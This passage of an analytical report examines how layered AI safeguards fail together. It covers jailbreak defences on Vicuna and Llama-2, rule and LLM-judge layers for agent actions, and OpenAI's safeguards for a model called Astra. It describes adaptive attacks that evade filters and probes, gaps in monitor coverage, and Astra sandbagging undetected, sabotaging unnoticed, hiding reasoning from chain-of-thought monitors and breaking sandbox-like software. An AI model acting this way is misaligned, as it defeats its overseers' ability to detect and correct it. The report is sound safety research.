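A high block rate can also be misleading. On a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, and the outcomes correlated closely with those of the unprotected model (phi = 0.965).

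### The assembled stack

The next table compares three measures of how often attacks get past a stack of safeguards on Vicuna. The first column is the product of the safeguards' separate miss rates. The second is the share of requests that succeeded against every safeguard when each was attacked separately. The third comes from attacking the assembled stack.

| Stack | Multiplied | Estimated from members | Measured | Best member alone |
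|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and anomaly filter | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 55% | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 55% | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter and perturbation check | 48% | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| All six without the guard classifier | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 0.4% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

None of the four pairs of safeguards did better than its best member. The stack of six let through 57.3% of attempts, compared with 64.7% for the perturbation check alone. The rate estimated from its individual members was 47.3%, so the stack achieved less than half of the expected improvement.

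Multiplying the members' miss rates gives an especially poor estimate here of how often they miss together. Each rate includes the model's own refusals, so a product of six rates counts the same refusals six times.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between the estimated and measured figures to interactions between the safeguards. Random variation between attack runs could explain much of the gap. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a phi of 0.62 between them, so both succeed on about 67%. Treating the two runs as two layers would give an estimated miss rate of 67% for a stack with no safeguards, when the true rate is 74%. That difference of 7 percentage points is about as large as the gaps for the four pairs. An estimate that combines separate attacks can therefore be too optimistic even if the layers do not interact.

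The attack succeeded 7 times in 300 against the full stack of seven safeguards, compared with 9 times against the guard classifier alone. These counts are too small to show whether the full stack works better than the classifier.

### The cost in harmless requests

The full stack refused 83 of the 100 harmless requests, while the unprotected model refused 8 and the guard classifier alone refused 26. Adding the other six safeguards to the guard classifier prevented two more harmful answers in 300 attempts and blocked 57 more of the 100 harmless requests.

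Separate tests would also have underestimated the number of unwanted refusals. Tested one at a time, the safeguards refused 60 different requests in total. The assembled stack refused those 60 and 23 others. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives or how it answers, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

Overlap between layers reduces the total number of false refusals, because a harmless request rejected by two layers is still only one false refusal. The seven safeguards rejected 60 harmless requests between them, compared with the 81 expected if they had refused independently. But in the assembled stack, interactions between the safeguards added more false refusals than the overlap had avoided.

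The stack refused 398 of 400 harmless requests from a separate benchmark that tests for excessive refusals, while the unprotected model refused 16% of them. These requests were unusually difficult because they resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

### A second adversary and a second model

Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the attack with a different adversary, which used a language model and made about a thirtieth as many attempts. It succeeded against the unprotected model 22% of the time, down from 74%, but the guard classifier's miss rate rose from 3% to 19%.

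The guard classifier's apparent strength therefore depended on the adversary. Its 19% is hardly below the unprotected model's 22% under the same adversary, although the two figures come from separate searches, not identical prompts. A developer who tested only against the first adversary would have kept the guard classifier and perhaps dropped everything else.

The result for pairs did hold under the second adversary. Two runs against the unprotected model correlated with a phi of about 0.30, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than 0.03.

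The results on Llama-2, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna, are less informative. The first adversary succeeded against the unprotected model in only 15% of attempts, and agreement between runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too wide a range to judge any pair of safeguards. Difficulty explained 34% of the association, compared with 71% on Vicuna. The stack of six again had a higher miss rate (6.3%) than the estimate from its members (1.3%), and it did no better than its best member (5.3%).

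The full stack on Llama-2 had no misses in 300 attempts. These were three runs of the same 100 requests, so they don't provide the 299 independent trials without a miss needed to support a claim of at most 1% misses. The stack also refused all 500 harmless requests, so it may have had no misses simply because it refuses everything.

### Rules and judges for agent actions

Yang's layers check the actions an AI agent proposes instead of requests to a model. An agent with access to a computer might delete a database or publish a password in a single step. The 560 actions that the layers should have blocked came from a set of 1,119 written examples.

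The four judges were GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude. Two of them each missed 10.5% of the actions, and their joint miss rate of 5.2%, reported earlier, corresponds to a phi of about 0.43. The rule layer missed more, 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the actions were missed by both it and one of those two judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Judges could also refer an action to a human. Yang counted these referrals as catches in a lenient count and as misses in a strict one. The figures above use the lenient count. Which count is more appropriate depends on whether anyone is available to review the referrals, and his experiment included no human reviewers.

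### Equivalent independent layers

To compare stacks of different sizes, Yang calculated how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the two judges, g is 10.5% and the joint miss rate is 5.2%, which gives 1.32. The second judge therefore added about a third of an independent layer. For the rule layer and a judge, g is 11.9% and the joint miss rate is 1.25% before rounding, which gives 2.06.

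The following results use the strict count.

| Stack | Actions that every layer missed, out of 560 | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and any one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

The rules combined with any one judge missed fewer actions than all four judges together. Under the lenient count this advantage mostly disappeared, because the four judges missed only 5 actions and the rules with one judge missed 2 to 10.

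The measure's minimum value depends on how much the layers' miss rates differ. If one layer misses 10% of cases and another misses 1%, and the first misses every case the second does, the formula gives 1.33 equivalent layers instead of 1. The minimum was close to 1 for most of Yang's pairs, so the difference between the rules and the judges is not an artefact of the formula.

The measure also does not reflect how good the layers are. Two independent layers that each miss half of all cases count as two equivalent layers, even though together they miss a quarter of cases.

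### What another layer adds

Yang also measured directly how many missed actions a new layer would catch. He took each of the four possible sets of three judges and added either the rule layer or the fourth judge. Across the four sets, the rules caught 86 of the actions that the judges had missed, while the fourth judge caught 22. These are strict totals, and they count an action more than once if several sets missed it. The lenient totals were 31 and 21.

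A layer's score when tested alone was a poor guide to what it added to the stack. An extra package of rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's own strict miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the actions on its own, yet it caught nine that the judges had let through.

### Judges from different vendors

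Pairing judges from different vendors helped little. In the strict count, pairs of Claude judges were worth 1.22 to 1.32 independent layers, and pairs of one Claude judge and GPT-5.5 were worth 1.34 to 1.44.

The advantage looked about twice as large in the lenient count, which treats referrals to a human as catches. This was mainly because GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 actions, while the other judges referred between 2 and 17. GPT-5.5's miss rate was 1.4% with referrals counted as catches and 9.8% without. Choosing judges by the lenient figure would reward referring difficult cases, which helps only if a person then deals with them.

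A judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, did no better. Its pairings with each of the other four judges on 431 actions gave between 1.26 and 1.34 equivalent layers in the strict count. The pairing with GPT-5.5 scored lowest, even though the two models came from different companies and Yang had collected their verdicts separately.

This matches Kim and colleagues' earlier finding that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Yang used only general-purpose chat models as judges, so he could not say whether a classifier trained for this one task would share fewer misses with them.

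### Rules on unfamiliar cases

The rule layer's overall miss rate of 13.4% combines very different results from three collections of actions:

| Collection | Actions to block | Rule layer's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| The set used to tune the rules | 129 | 6.2% |
| A set written later by the same project, which added rules when cases exposed gaps | 344 | 6.1% |
| A set from cloud computing and other areas the rules did not target | 87 | 52.9% |

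On the unfamiliar set, the rules missed 46 of 87 actions. If their misses are independent of a judge's, they let through about half of what the judge misses. Adding a rule layer would then still help, but much less than the overall figures suggest. In twelve direct comparisons on this set, a stack of rules and a judge beat a stack of two judges only once in the strict count and never in the lenient one.

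Yang also tested the layers on 558 risky pieces of code collected by another team. The rules missed 77% of them, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. When the rules were paired with a judge, their misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, so the near-independence seen on the first three collections may not extend to harder material.

### Why independence remained unproven

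The rules and judges had few joint misses, but that doesn't show that they fail independently. Yang used an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed by the odds that it misses an action the rules caught. A ratio of 1 means no association. Before collecting the new judge verdicts, he decided to call a pair independent only if a 90% confidence interval for this ratio lay entirely between 0.5 and 2.

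None of the four pairs passed. The rules and GPT-5.5 had only two joint misses in the lenient count, and their interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02. For three of the pairs, the interval would have been too wide even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1.

Yang had also planned a looser test, which required phi to be below 0.30. All four pairs passed, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and the Claude Sonnet judge, even though its odds ratio of 8.5 showed a clear association. Yang therefore rejected the test, as he had said in advance he would if this happened.

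Combining the three collections may also have hidden some overlap. When Yang compared actions only with others from the same collection, the odds ratios for all four pairs rose above 1, to between 1.7 and 4.0, suggesting shared misses, but none was statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that any association between the rules and the judges was too weak for 560 cases to detect.

### Probes and classifiers at AI companies

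Developers have published some evidence that probes and ordinary classifiers make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards at Anthropic, Claude's developer. It compares a probe inside Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain dangerous information. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores did with each other.

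Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier also worked better than using either alone or averaging the two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues set every system to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, so the combination's advantage did not come from refusing more. They had trained the probe and the classifiers on similar data, which suggests that reading internal activity can provide different information even without different training examples.

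This evidence is weaker than a measured phi for misses because the correlation compares how the systems ranked all the exchanges, most of which they may have handled correctly. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data they tested it on, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier.

Anthropic's final system uses the probe to screen every exchange and sends only suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the classifier. This saves a lot of computing but reduces redundancy. The probe is the equivalent of a single load path for any exchange it scores as safe, because the classifier never checks those exchanges.

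Testers made roughly 198,000 attempts to break the assembled system over about 1,700 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that worked on more than five of eight target questions. The stack around Vicuna rejected most harmless requests, but this system refused 0.05% of real traffic, so an assembled stack does not have to refuse that often.

In an earlier comparison, Anthropic replaced two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, with a single classifier that read both together. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the pair and 2 in 226,000 against the single classifier. At the pair's rate, testers would have found about four in the second test, so the difference could be chance. Still, the results are no evidence that splitting the exchange between two classifiers was safer than having one read all of it.

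At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their chosen probe and a Gemini 2.5 Flash model acting as a classifier had different strengths:

| Type of harmful request | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests within very long texts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
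| Conversations that gradually become harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known methods of evading safeguards | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New attempts written to evade safeguards | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did better than Gemini on long texts and known methods, and Gemini did better on gradual conversations and new attempts, but both did worst on new attempts. If the five types were equally common and misses were independent within each type, both layers would miss the same 2.7% of requests, compared with 1.9% from multiplying their average miss rates. Kramár and colleagues did not report how often the two missed the same request, so the true figure could be higher.

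They also combined the two by letting the probe decide clear cases and sending about 8% of requests to Gemini. The combination had a lower overall error than either alone, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The error measure gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests, so a lower value does not necessarily mean fewer misses.

### From test cases to frontier systems

Alotaibi and Ahmed and Yang agree that difficulty accounts for a large part of shared misses, but neither study could identify what caused the rest. Both recommend testing the assembled stack, because the safeguards' separate scores predicted its performance poorly.

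The results differ most on simple layers that search for patterns in text. Yang's rules were the most useful addition to a set of judges, while the two text filters around Vicuna did nothing against the adaptive search. The difference is probably due to the adversary. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from an older, fixed attack but none from the search that adapted to it. Yang warns that an attacker who knows his rules could write actions that match none of them. A layer that works differently from AI judges may therefore share few misses with them in ordinary use but still be easy to evade deliberately.

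Yang's results for judges are more relevant to current systems because he used recent commercial models of the kind developers might deploy. His cases are less realistic because people or language models wrote them as examples. For the unfamiliar set, the project also discarded actions on which two labellers disagreed. Real actions will include more ambiguous ones, and judges' errors may overlap more or less on those than they did here.

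The percentages from Vicuna and Llama-2 should not be applied to frontier systems. Both models date from 2023 and are very small by current standards, and the tests covered only single requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed make no claim about larger models, commercial stacks or longer conversations.

Testing a stronger stack would not easily fill this gap, because phi can be measured only when layers fail fairly often. Testers of Anthropic's assembled system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and one failure is not enough to calculate a correlation.

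## How do developers and regulators credit layered safeguards now?

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 after judging that the safeguards around it were sufficient. It published refusal rates for the model alone and some results for the model and safeguards together. Its public case for the release includes no equivalent of aviation's 99% (A-basis) and 90% (B-basis) levels, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI lowered the standard for each layer because of the others.

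Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the planned safeguards two days before the release. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) and the much longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day of the release.

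| Document | Layers | Figures for single layers | Independence | Tests of the assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Path to Astra* | Refusals, classifiers, offline detection, alignment, monitoring | Refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks | Not discussed | Red-teaming still under way |
| *Safety overview* | Mainly alignment and monitoring | No miss rates | Not discussed | Mentioned without results |
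| *System Card* | All of the above, plus vetting of users | Several refusal rates | Separate training meant to reduce correlation | Yes, by OpenAI and outside testers |

### The argument for several layers

OpenAI calls its approach defence in depth. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it argues that having several layers makes it less dependent on any one of them. If one fails, the others may still prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff in time to intervene.

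OpenAI changes how much it relies on each layer as a model moves towards release. During training, it is less certain that the model is aligned (acts as its developer intends), so it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. This is a form of credit, because training can go ahead with weaker evidence of alignment if the sandbox is strong. Alignment and system-level controls become more important once people outside the company can use the model. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access.

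OpenAI also argues in the system card that it worries less about a single answer on biological or chemical weapons getting past one layer, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Refusals, blocks and account bans would slow the attacker down at each step.

Suppose a project needs five harmful answers, and each request has a 20% chance of getting through. An attacker who tried only once for each answer would get all five in 0.03% of cases, but one who kept rewording the requests would need only about 25 on average. The outcome then depends heavily on bans. If each blocked request carries a 5% chance of a permanent ban, the attacker still gets all five answers in 40% of cases. If it carries a 50% chance, that falls to 0.4%, as long as the attacker can't open another account.

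These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A universal jailbreak, which works on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned, could get an attacker through all five steps. OpenAI thinks such jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, so it tries to make them slow and expensive to find.

### Which layers back each other up

Two safeguards in a row are not necessarily redundant. For example, Astra's misuse monitor has two tiers. In the first, fast classifiers decide whether a message concerns biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity. If any classifier flags the message, it goes to a "safety reasoner", a model that is trained to apply OpenAI's policy in more detail and that blocks high-risk answers.

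The first-tier classifiers back each other up because a flag from any one of them is enough to send a message to the second-stage reasoner. As in Anthropic's two-stage system, the second stage never receives what the first one missed, and it can wrongly release what the first one caught. If, for example, the first tier misses 1% of harmful messages and the reasoner wrongly clears 4% of the harmful ones it receives, the monitor as a whole misses about 5%. The reasoner is there to protect harmless conversations. Without it, OpenAI would have to block almost everything that sounded like biology or computer security.

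Refusal training backs up this monitor, since a harmful answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the monitor lets it through. OpenAI trains Astra's biological refusals separately from its classifiers and offline safeguards "to decorrelate our safeguards", so it recognises that their misses may overlap. It doesn't give a measured correlation with that explanation. Separate training may keep one layer's mistakes from carrying over to another, but it doesn't make difficult cases any easier, and their difficulty is a likely reason why Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed together.

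Some safeguards act before anyone sends a request. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes methods its members use to limit a model's knowledge, such as filtering the training data or making the model unlearn something. These methods don't depend on recognising disguised requests, so they may be less likely to fail on the same requests as classifiers. However, an attacker could still supply the missing knowledge or find it elsewhere.

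### A 5% check on the first screen

OpenAI also monitors its agents for misaligned behaviour, and here it does check some of what the first layer clears. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system as of October 2026. Probes screen an agent's work first, an AI reviewer examines what they flag, and an investigative agent looks more closely at what the reviewer flags. The reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes cleared.

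The sample adds little protection by itself. If the probes miss 10% of harmful actions and the reviewer would catch 80% of those, checking 5% of the missed actions lowers the overall miss rate from 10% to 9.6%, while checking all of them would lower it to 2%. The system therefore depends on the probes missing very little, and OpenAI sets them to flag as much as possible, even though this causes more false alarms.

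The sample is more useful as a measurement, but it can make the probes look better than they are when the reviewer misses the same harmful actions. Suppose 10,000 harmful actions occur and the probes miss 1,000, about 50 of which end up in the sample. If the reviewer catches 40, OpenAI can multiply by 20 and estimate that the probes missed 800. If the reviewer shares many of the probes' blind spots and catches only 20, the estimate falls to 400.

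The reviewer checks frontier training runs and the internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without probes screening them first. For these uses, it is no longer limited to what the probes flag and a small sample of the rest.

### What the tests of Astra measured

OpenAI's published figures for Astra come from both tests of the model alone and tests of the stack. The next table gives some of these figures, with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, for comparison. "Dual-use" requests have both legitimate and harmful purposes.

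| Requests | What OpenAI or the outside tester tested | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks | The model's refusals | 91.5% refused | 59% refused |
| Severe biological requests | The model alone | 99.8% safe | 94.3% safe |
| Dual-use biological requests | The model alone | 97.0% safe | 91.1% safe |
| Biological requests that SecureBio thought the model should refuse | The model with safeguards | 82.9% refused | 66.2% refused |

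The lowest figure for Astra comes from the test with the most layers. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, used different requests, so the low figure doesn't mean the extra layers made Astra less safe. Some of the answers that got through may also have been much less dangerous than others. To learn what the extra layers contribute, a tester would need to send the same requests to the model with and without them, as Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend.

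In SecureBio's test, Astra's safeguarded configuration also refused more harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did (4.7% compared with 1%), so some of the improvement may come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

Comparing the percentages with a basis value also requires knowing how many cases were tested. One failure in 500 independent, randomly drawn cases, for example, would give a 99.8% score and support the claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% fail. A 91.5% refusal rate is just above the 90% in the B-basis definition, but showing with 95% confidence that the true rate was at least 90% would take more than 1,000 independent prompts. OpenAI also chose many of its test prompts because they were hard, so the results don't estimate how often Astra fails in ordinary use.

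Because repeated attempts raise an attacker's chances, OpenAI also ran a test in which an automated attacker adapts to the model's replies over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, but this test again covered only the model.

The red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, covered the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI's own testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which real attackers can't. One part of the automated testing used computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no successful exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, but the search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. OpenAI added further protections against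 them.

Four private companies also attacked the safeguard stack and could see which stage had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which cover both how much forbidden help a jailbreak obtains and how much it damages the model's abilities. A jailbreak that makes the model incompetent is of little use to an attacker.

These tests cover the assembled stack, but they don't yield a joint miss rate and can't replace 299 independent trials without a miss. They show that a certain amount of skilled effort failed, which may be a more useful measure against an attacker who is willing to keep searching.

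### When a better model weakens its backup

OpenAI calls alignment its "primary lever" against harmful behaviour by the model itself and describes monitoring as an additional layer. It reports that alignment improved from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, but that Astra is harder to monitor.

Much of the monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Astra has more control over this reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that this evidence comes largely from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring.

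The change also makes one piece of evidence for better alignment harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour, more missed misbehaviour or both. A different test in *Path to Astra* is easier to interpret because it looked for a specific action. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

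A monitor that worked well on GPT-5.6 Sol therefore needs new tests on Astra, even if the monitor is unchanged. Boeing's redesigned tailplane similarly needed new tests before the 1977 crash at Lusaka.

Training one layer can also damage another. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's chain of thought during training. Otherwise, training could reward the model for hiding its intentions from the monitor that reads its chain of thought.

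In the system card, OpenAI describes testing whether Astra could break software inspired by parts of its internal systems, such as file readers and the proxies that control outgoing network traffic. OpenAI borrows an engineering term to call the security of this software "not load bearing", because containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines provide further layers of protection for some of it. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

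The outer layers deserve that trust only if they can withstand the same model. In a separate test, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and gained control of it within 12 hours. OpenAI doesn't name the system, so this does not show that Astra could escape from OpenAI's own infrastructure. Still, a model skilled enough to break the first barrier is more likely to break the second. The attacker's skill affects every barrier at once, just as a bad batch of metal affects every part made from it. OpenAI wrote in its November account that its agents' July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

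### Backup that depends on the product

The coverage of Astra's misalignment monitor varies with how the model is used. The monitor can pause a conversation in ChatGPT or Codex. It does not run on the Chat Completions API, one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, because the model can't reason and use tools there at the same time. On another interface, the Responses API, some requests aren't linked to earlier ones. The monitor checks those requests and can send an alert, but it can't reconstruct the full sequence of actions or stop it automatically.

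Astra's refusal training has less backup from other safeguards in some deployments than in others, so testing the layered safeguards in ChatGPT supports only limited claims about the APIs.

The monitor also works alongside the agent without approving each action in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It may catch a long intrusion after the first few steps, but it provides little backup against a single command that deletes a database.

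### One model with several sets of safeguards

OpenAI offers Astra with different restrictions for different users. For accounts OpenAI considers higher-risk, Astra refuses most dual-use cybersecurity work. Approved defenders can get access through a programme called Daybreak Blue, which permits much more.

The programme's results show how much the ordinary safeguards block. With Daybreak Blue, Astra's completion rate rises from 2.4% to 92% for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a security flaw is real, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for authorised practice attacks. Even with this access, Astra fully completes only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber work, including activity outside the programme's intended scope.

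OpenAI says stronger verification and accountability support the more permissive settings. Its access programmes for vetted users keep monitoring in place and still block the highest-risk kinds of help. The safeguards therefore depend less on what is requested and more on who requests it.

The identity check is a different kind of layer, which may be an advantage. A criminal who can reword a request to fool both the model and a classifier can't get past an identity check that way. But if the criminal steals a vetted user's account, the check fails for every request sent from it. OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities in its threat model. To compare the two settings, it would need to know how often such accounts are compromised and how quickly its monitoring would detect this, and the completion rates don't measure either.

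### Safety cases for training

Other industries often bring this kind of evidence together in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for a stack of safeguards would have to explain why the layers are sufficient together, so it is a natural place to claim and defend credit for redundancy.

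In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

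Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, gives more of the procedure. Each case has to cover three technical safeguards:

- alignment training, including repairs to tasks that a model could pass by cheating
- containment of the model in a secure sandbox
- live monitoring, with an automatic pause if staff don't respond to a priority alert in time.

Someone other than the case's author then looks for weaknesses in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond to the report. Senior leaders review the case, and each can veto the run.

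The vetoes are also a kind of redundancy, with people as the layers. If all the leaders rely on the same document, they may all miss the same mistake, however many hold a veto. The dissent report helps by giving them a second account of the evidence, especially if its author can examine the original data and not just the training team's summary.

OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing all affected runs if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. But according to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. They would not, for example, settle how much testing Astra's classifiers need given its good refusal training.

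### Who decides what is sufficient

OpenAI decides under its own policy whether safeguards are good enough for a release. The 2025 version of that policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, describes the safeguards OpenAI expects to need and how it will confirm that they are sufficient. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company says it will set out the evidence in a Safeguards Report, "consistent with our principle of defense in depth". An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

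OpenAI followed this process for Astra and published a summary of its internal report as part of the system card. The full report contains details that might help attackers, so it could include unpublished figures on joint misses. Publicly, OpenAI concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework doesn't discuss what level of assurance would be enough. It also argues that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a model won't act harmfully on rare occasions after release. A model that misbehaved once in 100,000 cases would have about a 99.7% chance of getting through a 299-case test without misbehaving.

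The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, disagrees with what he sees as the policy's assumption that ordinary defence in depth will be enough for High-level threats and probably for those at Critical, the next level up. His objection is hard to settle without an agreed miss rate for the combined safeguards, because two people can accept every published test result for Astra and still disagree about whether the overall protection is enough.

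The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. Astra's release the following month therefore relied on a policy that OpenAI had already decided to replace.

Legal requirements are also beginning to apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's approach is still based on its Preparedness Framework, and the company says some of its internal practices exceed current legal requirements.

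An aircraft manufacturer that wants credit for redundancy starts from a public rule. For Astra, OpenAI itself chose the layers, ran or commissioned the tests described in the system card, and decided what result was good enough. Outside testers could report weaknesses, but they had no published joint miss rate to use as a standard for passing or failing the stack.

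## How much credit could a stack of AI safeguards earn?

A stack of AI safeguards could earn some credit for redundancy, but only as much as tests of the whole stack support. Showing that each layer misses at most 10% of cases and multiplying the miss rates would take less testing. But this works only if the layers rarely miss the same cases, and proving that takes more testing than the method saves. The percentages also come from aviation, where they describe something different.

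### Where the comparison with aircraft parts breaks down

In aviation, the 99% and 90% are shares of pieces of material. A stiffener may be weak in one wing and sound in the next. Copies of an AI model are nearly identical, so for AI safeguards the percentages have to be shares of cases. A request that gets past the safeguards for one user will probably get past them for anyone who sends it.

The statistics still apply, because 299 clean trials support the same claim about randomly drawn requests as about randomly drawn bolts. Identical copies even have an advantage, because a developer can fix a weakness in all of them at once, while an airline has to repair its aeroplanes one by one.

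The copies are not perfectly consistent, however. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with settings meant to produce the same answer each time, and 6.3% of the responses changed. They attribute the changes to tiny arithmetic differences that depend on which other prompts the computer processes in the same batch. A safeguard that stops a request once may therefore let it through the next time.

A more serious difference is that hostile users, unlike gusts, look for weak points. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna, the middle-stage probe blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the 300 prompts that an automated search had adapted to get past it. Testing more of the original requests would not have revealed this weakness.

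Aviation partly addresses this by testing under severe conditions, such as the highest temperature a control surface will reach. A developer can similarly take its test cases from skilled attackers who know the safeguards. The result then applies to attackers of about that skill and patience. But nobody can draw a random sample of attacks that haven't been invented yet, so the result can't support a 99% claim about all future attacks.

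This objection is weaker for accidents. An agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake hasn't chosen its action to get past the monitor, so a random sample of past agent activity is more informative.

AI models also change faster than materials do. An alloy made to an approved specification should behave next year much as it does today. In Yang's lenient count, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 actions it should have blocked, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Results can also differ for the same version. According to Yang's records, Claude Opus 4.8 missed 48 actions in one round of tests and 72 in another, where he presented the cases differently.

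The correlations between layers were steadier than the layers' miss rates. When Yang repeated the tests with a fixed version of each Claude model, phi ranged from −0.05 to 0.04 between the rules and each judge in the strict count, and from 0.34 to 0.58 between judges. Both ranges were close to his main results. An estimate of phi may therefore stay useful for longer than an estimate of a miss rate, at least while the cases stay the same.

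Developers can repeat the tests when a model changes, much as the maker of a 3D-printed part may have to test again after changing an important machine setting. Changes in what users ask for are harder to handle because they can happen without the developer's knowledge.

Testing a model version before release is also more like premium selection, where a factory tests every item before using it, than like sampling a material. Copies of a model version are nearly identical, so one set of tests covers them all. Premium selection lets a manufacturer use a higher design value without any backup members. Similarly, a developer would earn credit for measuring the stack it plans to deploy, however many layers it has. The parallel is incomplete because the tests still cover only a sample of the requests the model will receive.

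### From correlation to clean trials

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of cases, and the developer wants both to miss the same case at most 1% of the time. The next table applies the earlier formula for joint failures. It includes three phi values from Yang's strict count: the median for the rules paired with a judge (0.014), the median for two judges (0.43) and the highest for two judges (0.60).

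| Phi | Joint miss rate if each layer misses 10% | Miss rate allowed for each layer if the joint rate must be 1% | Clean trials needed for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 29 |
| 0.014 | 1.1% | 9.4% | 31 |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 3.6% | 82 |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 2.3% | 132 |
| 0.60 | 6.4% | 1.6% | 181 |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 299 |

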